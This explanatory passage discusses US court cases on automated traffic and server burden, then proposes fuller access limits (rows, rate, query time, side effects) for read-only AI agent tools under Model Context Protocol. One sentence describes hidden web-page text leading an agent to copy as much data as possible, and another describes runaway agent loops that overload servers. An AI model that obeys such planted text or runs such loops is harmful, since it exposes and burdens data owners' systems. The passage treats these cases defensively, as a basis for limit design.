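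In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court applied this definition to a flood of messages. A union had organised thousands of calls and e-mails that filled a home builder's voicemail boxes and kept its employees from using their e-mail. The court held that a transmission causes damage if it reduces the owner's ability to use a system, and it allowed the builder's damage claim to go ahead. It rejected a second claim, that the union had accessed the systems without authorisation, because anybody could call or e-mail the company.

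An accidental overload would still rarely be a crime under the Act. One offence requires the sender to have intended the damage. Two others cover reckless or even unintended damage, but only if the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), another appeals court thought that "without authorisation" probably doesn't apply to web pages open to everyone. The historian, who had permission to use the database and meant no harm, would very likely be safe. An operator who deliberately kept an agent running after learning that it was crashing someone's server would be in a weaker position, since a court could infer intent.

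The Act also allows civil lawsuits, usually only if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. That loss includes the cost of responding to the incident and revenue lost because service stopped. Two engineers at $100 an hour would reach $5,000 after 25 hours each, so a large company could meet the threshold in a few days. A volunteer archive with no paid staff or sales might struggle to show such a loss, even after a worse outage.

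Site owners have also sued for trespass to chattels, an older civil claim for interference with someone's movable property. Two cases under California law show what matters in such a claim.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the defendant ran a site that let people search many auction sites at once. Its crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay blocked 169 of the addresses it believed the crawler was using, but the requests continued through other machines. They made up at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received, and eBay didn't show that they had caused an outage. But a federal judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches while the case continued. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using capacity that belonged to eBay, and that if other companies did the same, their combined crawling could slow eBay's system or take it down. The companies later settled.

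In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court ruled four to three for Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee who had sent critical e-mails to as many as 35,000 employees on six occasions over almost two years. Intel had asked him to stop and tried to block the e-mails, though its computers kept working normally. The court held that an electronic message isn't a trespass to chattels if it neither damages the computer system nor impairs its functioning. The time employees spent reading and discussing the e-mails didn't count as an injury to the computers.

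Bidder's Edge lost at the preliminary stage although it only read data, while Hamidi won despite sending messages that Intel's servers had to receive and store. The outcome depended on the actual or threatened burden on the machines. Hamidi's six mailings came to at most 210,000 messages in total, about as many as the requests Bidder's Edge made in two days.

The *Hamidi* court, however, read the eBay decision as resting on the threat of serious impairment from imitators, not on the small share of capacity that Bidder's Edge had already used. After *Hamidi*, a site owner in California needs evidence that the requests impaired the system or threatened to. Such evidence could be hard to get with agents, because a thousand operators may each send a tiny share of the traffic. The eBay judge's concern about imitators applies rather well to this situation, but an order against one operator wouldn't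 stop the others.

These cases came long before AI agents, and other states and countries have different rules. But they show that "the agent only read" isn't a complete legal defence.

### A more exact description of access

An owner can describe an agent's access more exactly by specifying what it may read, how fast, how many resources it may use and what side effects its reads may have. These limits add to the ban on writing and address most of the harms that the ban doesn't prevent.

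Model Context Protocol uses a tool named `execute_sql` as an example. It takes a region and a query, and runs the query on one of Google's cloud databases. Suppose the owner of the historian's database offers a similar tool through an account that can't write. The tool then qualifies for `readOnlyHint: true`, whether the model uses it to find one birthplace or to join every table in the database. A fuller description might look like this:

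| Question | Description | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the agent read? | Names, birth dates and birthplaces, up to 50,000 rows per task | Account permissions and a row counter |
| How fast? | Two queries at once per task, and eight for all agents together | The tool's server |
| At what cost? | Ten seconds per query, and ten minutes of query time per task | A statement timeout and a running total |
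| With what side effects? | One log entry per query, and no transaction left open between calls | Database settings and the tool's server |

The historian's task fits easily within these limits. If the agent asks about 500 scientists at a time, it needs 80 queries. At two seconds each, they use 160 seconds of query time, but finish in 80 seconds because two can run at once. The 40,000 rows also fit within the cap.

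These limits leave little room for a runaway loop. An agent that keeps two ten-second queries running uses up its ten minutes of query time in five minutes, and occupies two of the server's 40 workers while it does so. If a thousand agents start at once, they can occupy only eight workers together, which leaves 32 for people and for updates. Most of those agents would have to wait or be refused, which would delay or block their users' work.

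Limits on quantity, such as the row cap, help protect confidentiality as well as availability. If hidden text on a web page led the agent to copy as much as it could, the agent would get at most 50,000 rows with three columns, and none of the private notes that the database might also contain.

The right answers depend on the system. The owner of a service that charges by the amount of data scanned would state the third limit in money. A small website that serves the same pages to everyone may need only a rate limit. For a mailbox, the most important entry might be the last one, which states whether reading a message marks it as read.

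There is no standard way to give a client this information. Model Context Protocol allows developers to add their own fields to a tool, but ordinary clients ignore fields they don't recognise, so custom fields work best when one organisation runs both the server and the agents. Otherwise, the owner can put the limits in the tool's description, which the model can read before it chooses an action. The owner could also write clear error messages, such as "This task has used its ten minutes of query time", because the specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model.

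A standard field for the load a call puts on a server may eventually come. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* sets up a group to study new annotations, with four draft proposals on its first agenda. Judging by their titles, these cover trust, checks before a call and model preferences, but not load or rate. The maintainers ask what a client would do differently because of any new field. A load field would meet that test well, because the client could run heavy reads one at a time or ask a person before starting one. If a server understated the load, the client would be roughly as well off as it is today. Limits would still need to be enforced, since the field would only be a hint and couldn't stop a query.

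A fuller description takes work to write, and some of the numbers will be wrong at first. The owner can begin with generous limits and adjust them after looking at a few weeks of logs. The fuller description also improves automatic approval, because the client can approve every read within the limits and ask a person only when a task needs more. If the historian later wants the birthplaces of 200,000 scientists, the tool stops at 50,000 rows, and someone decides once whether to raise the cap instead of approving 400 separate queries.
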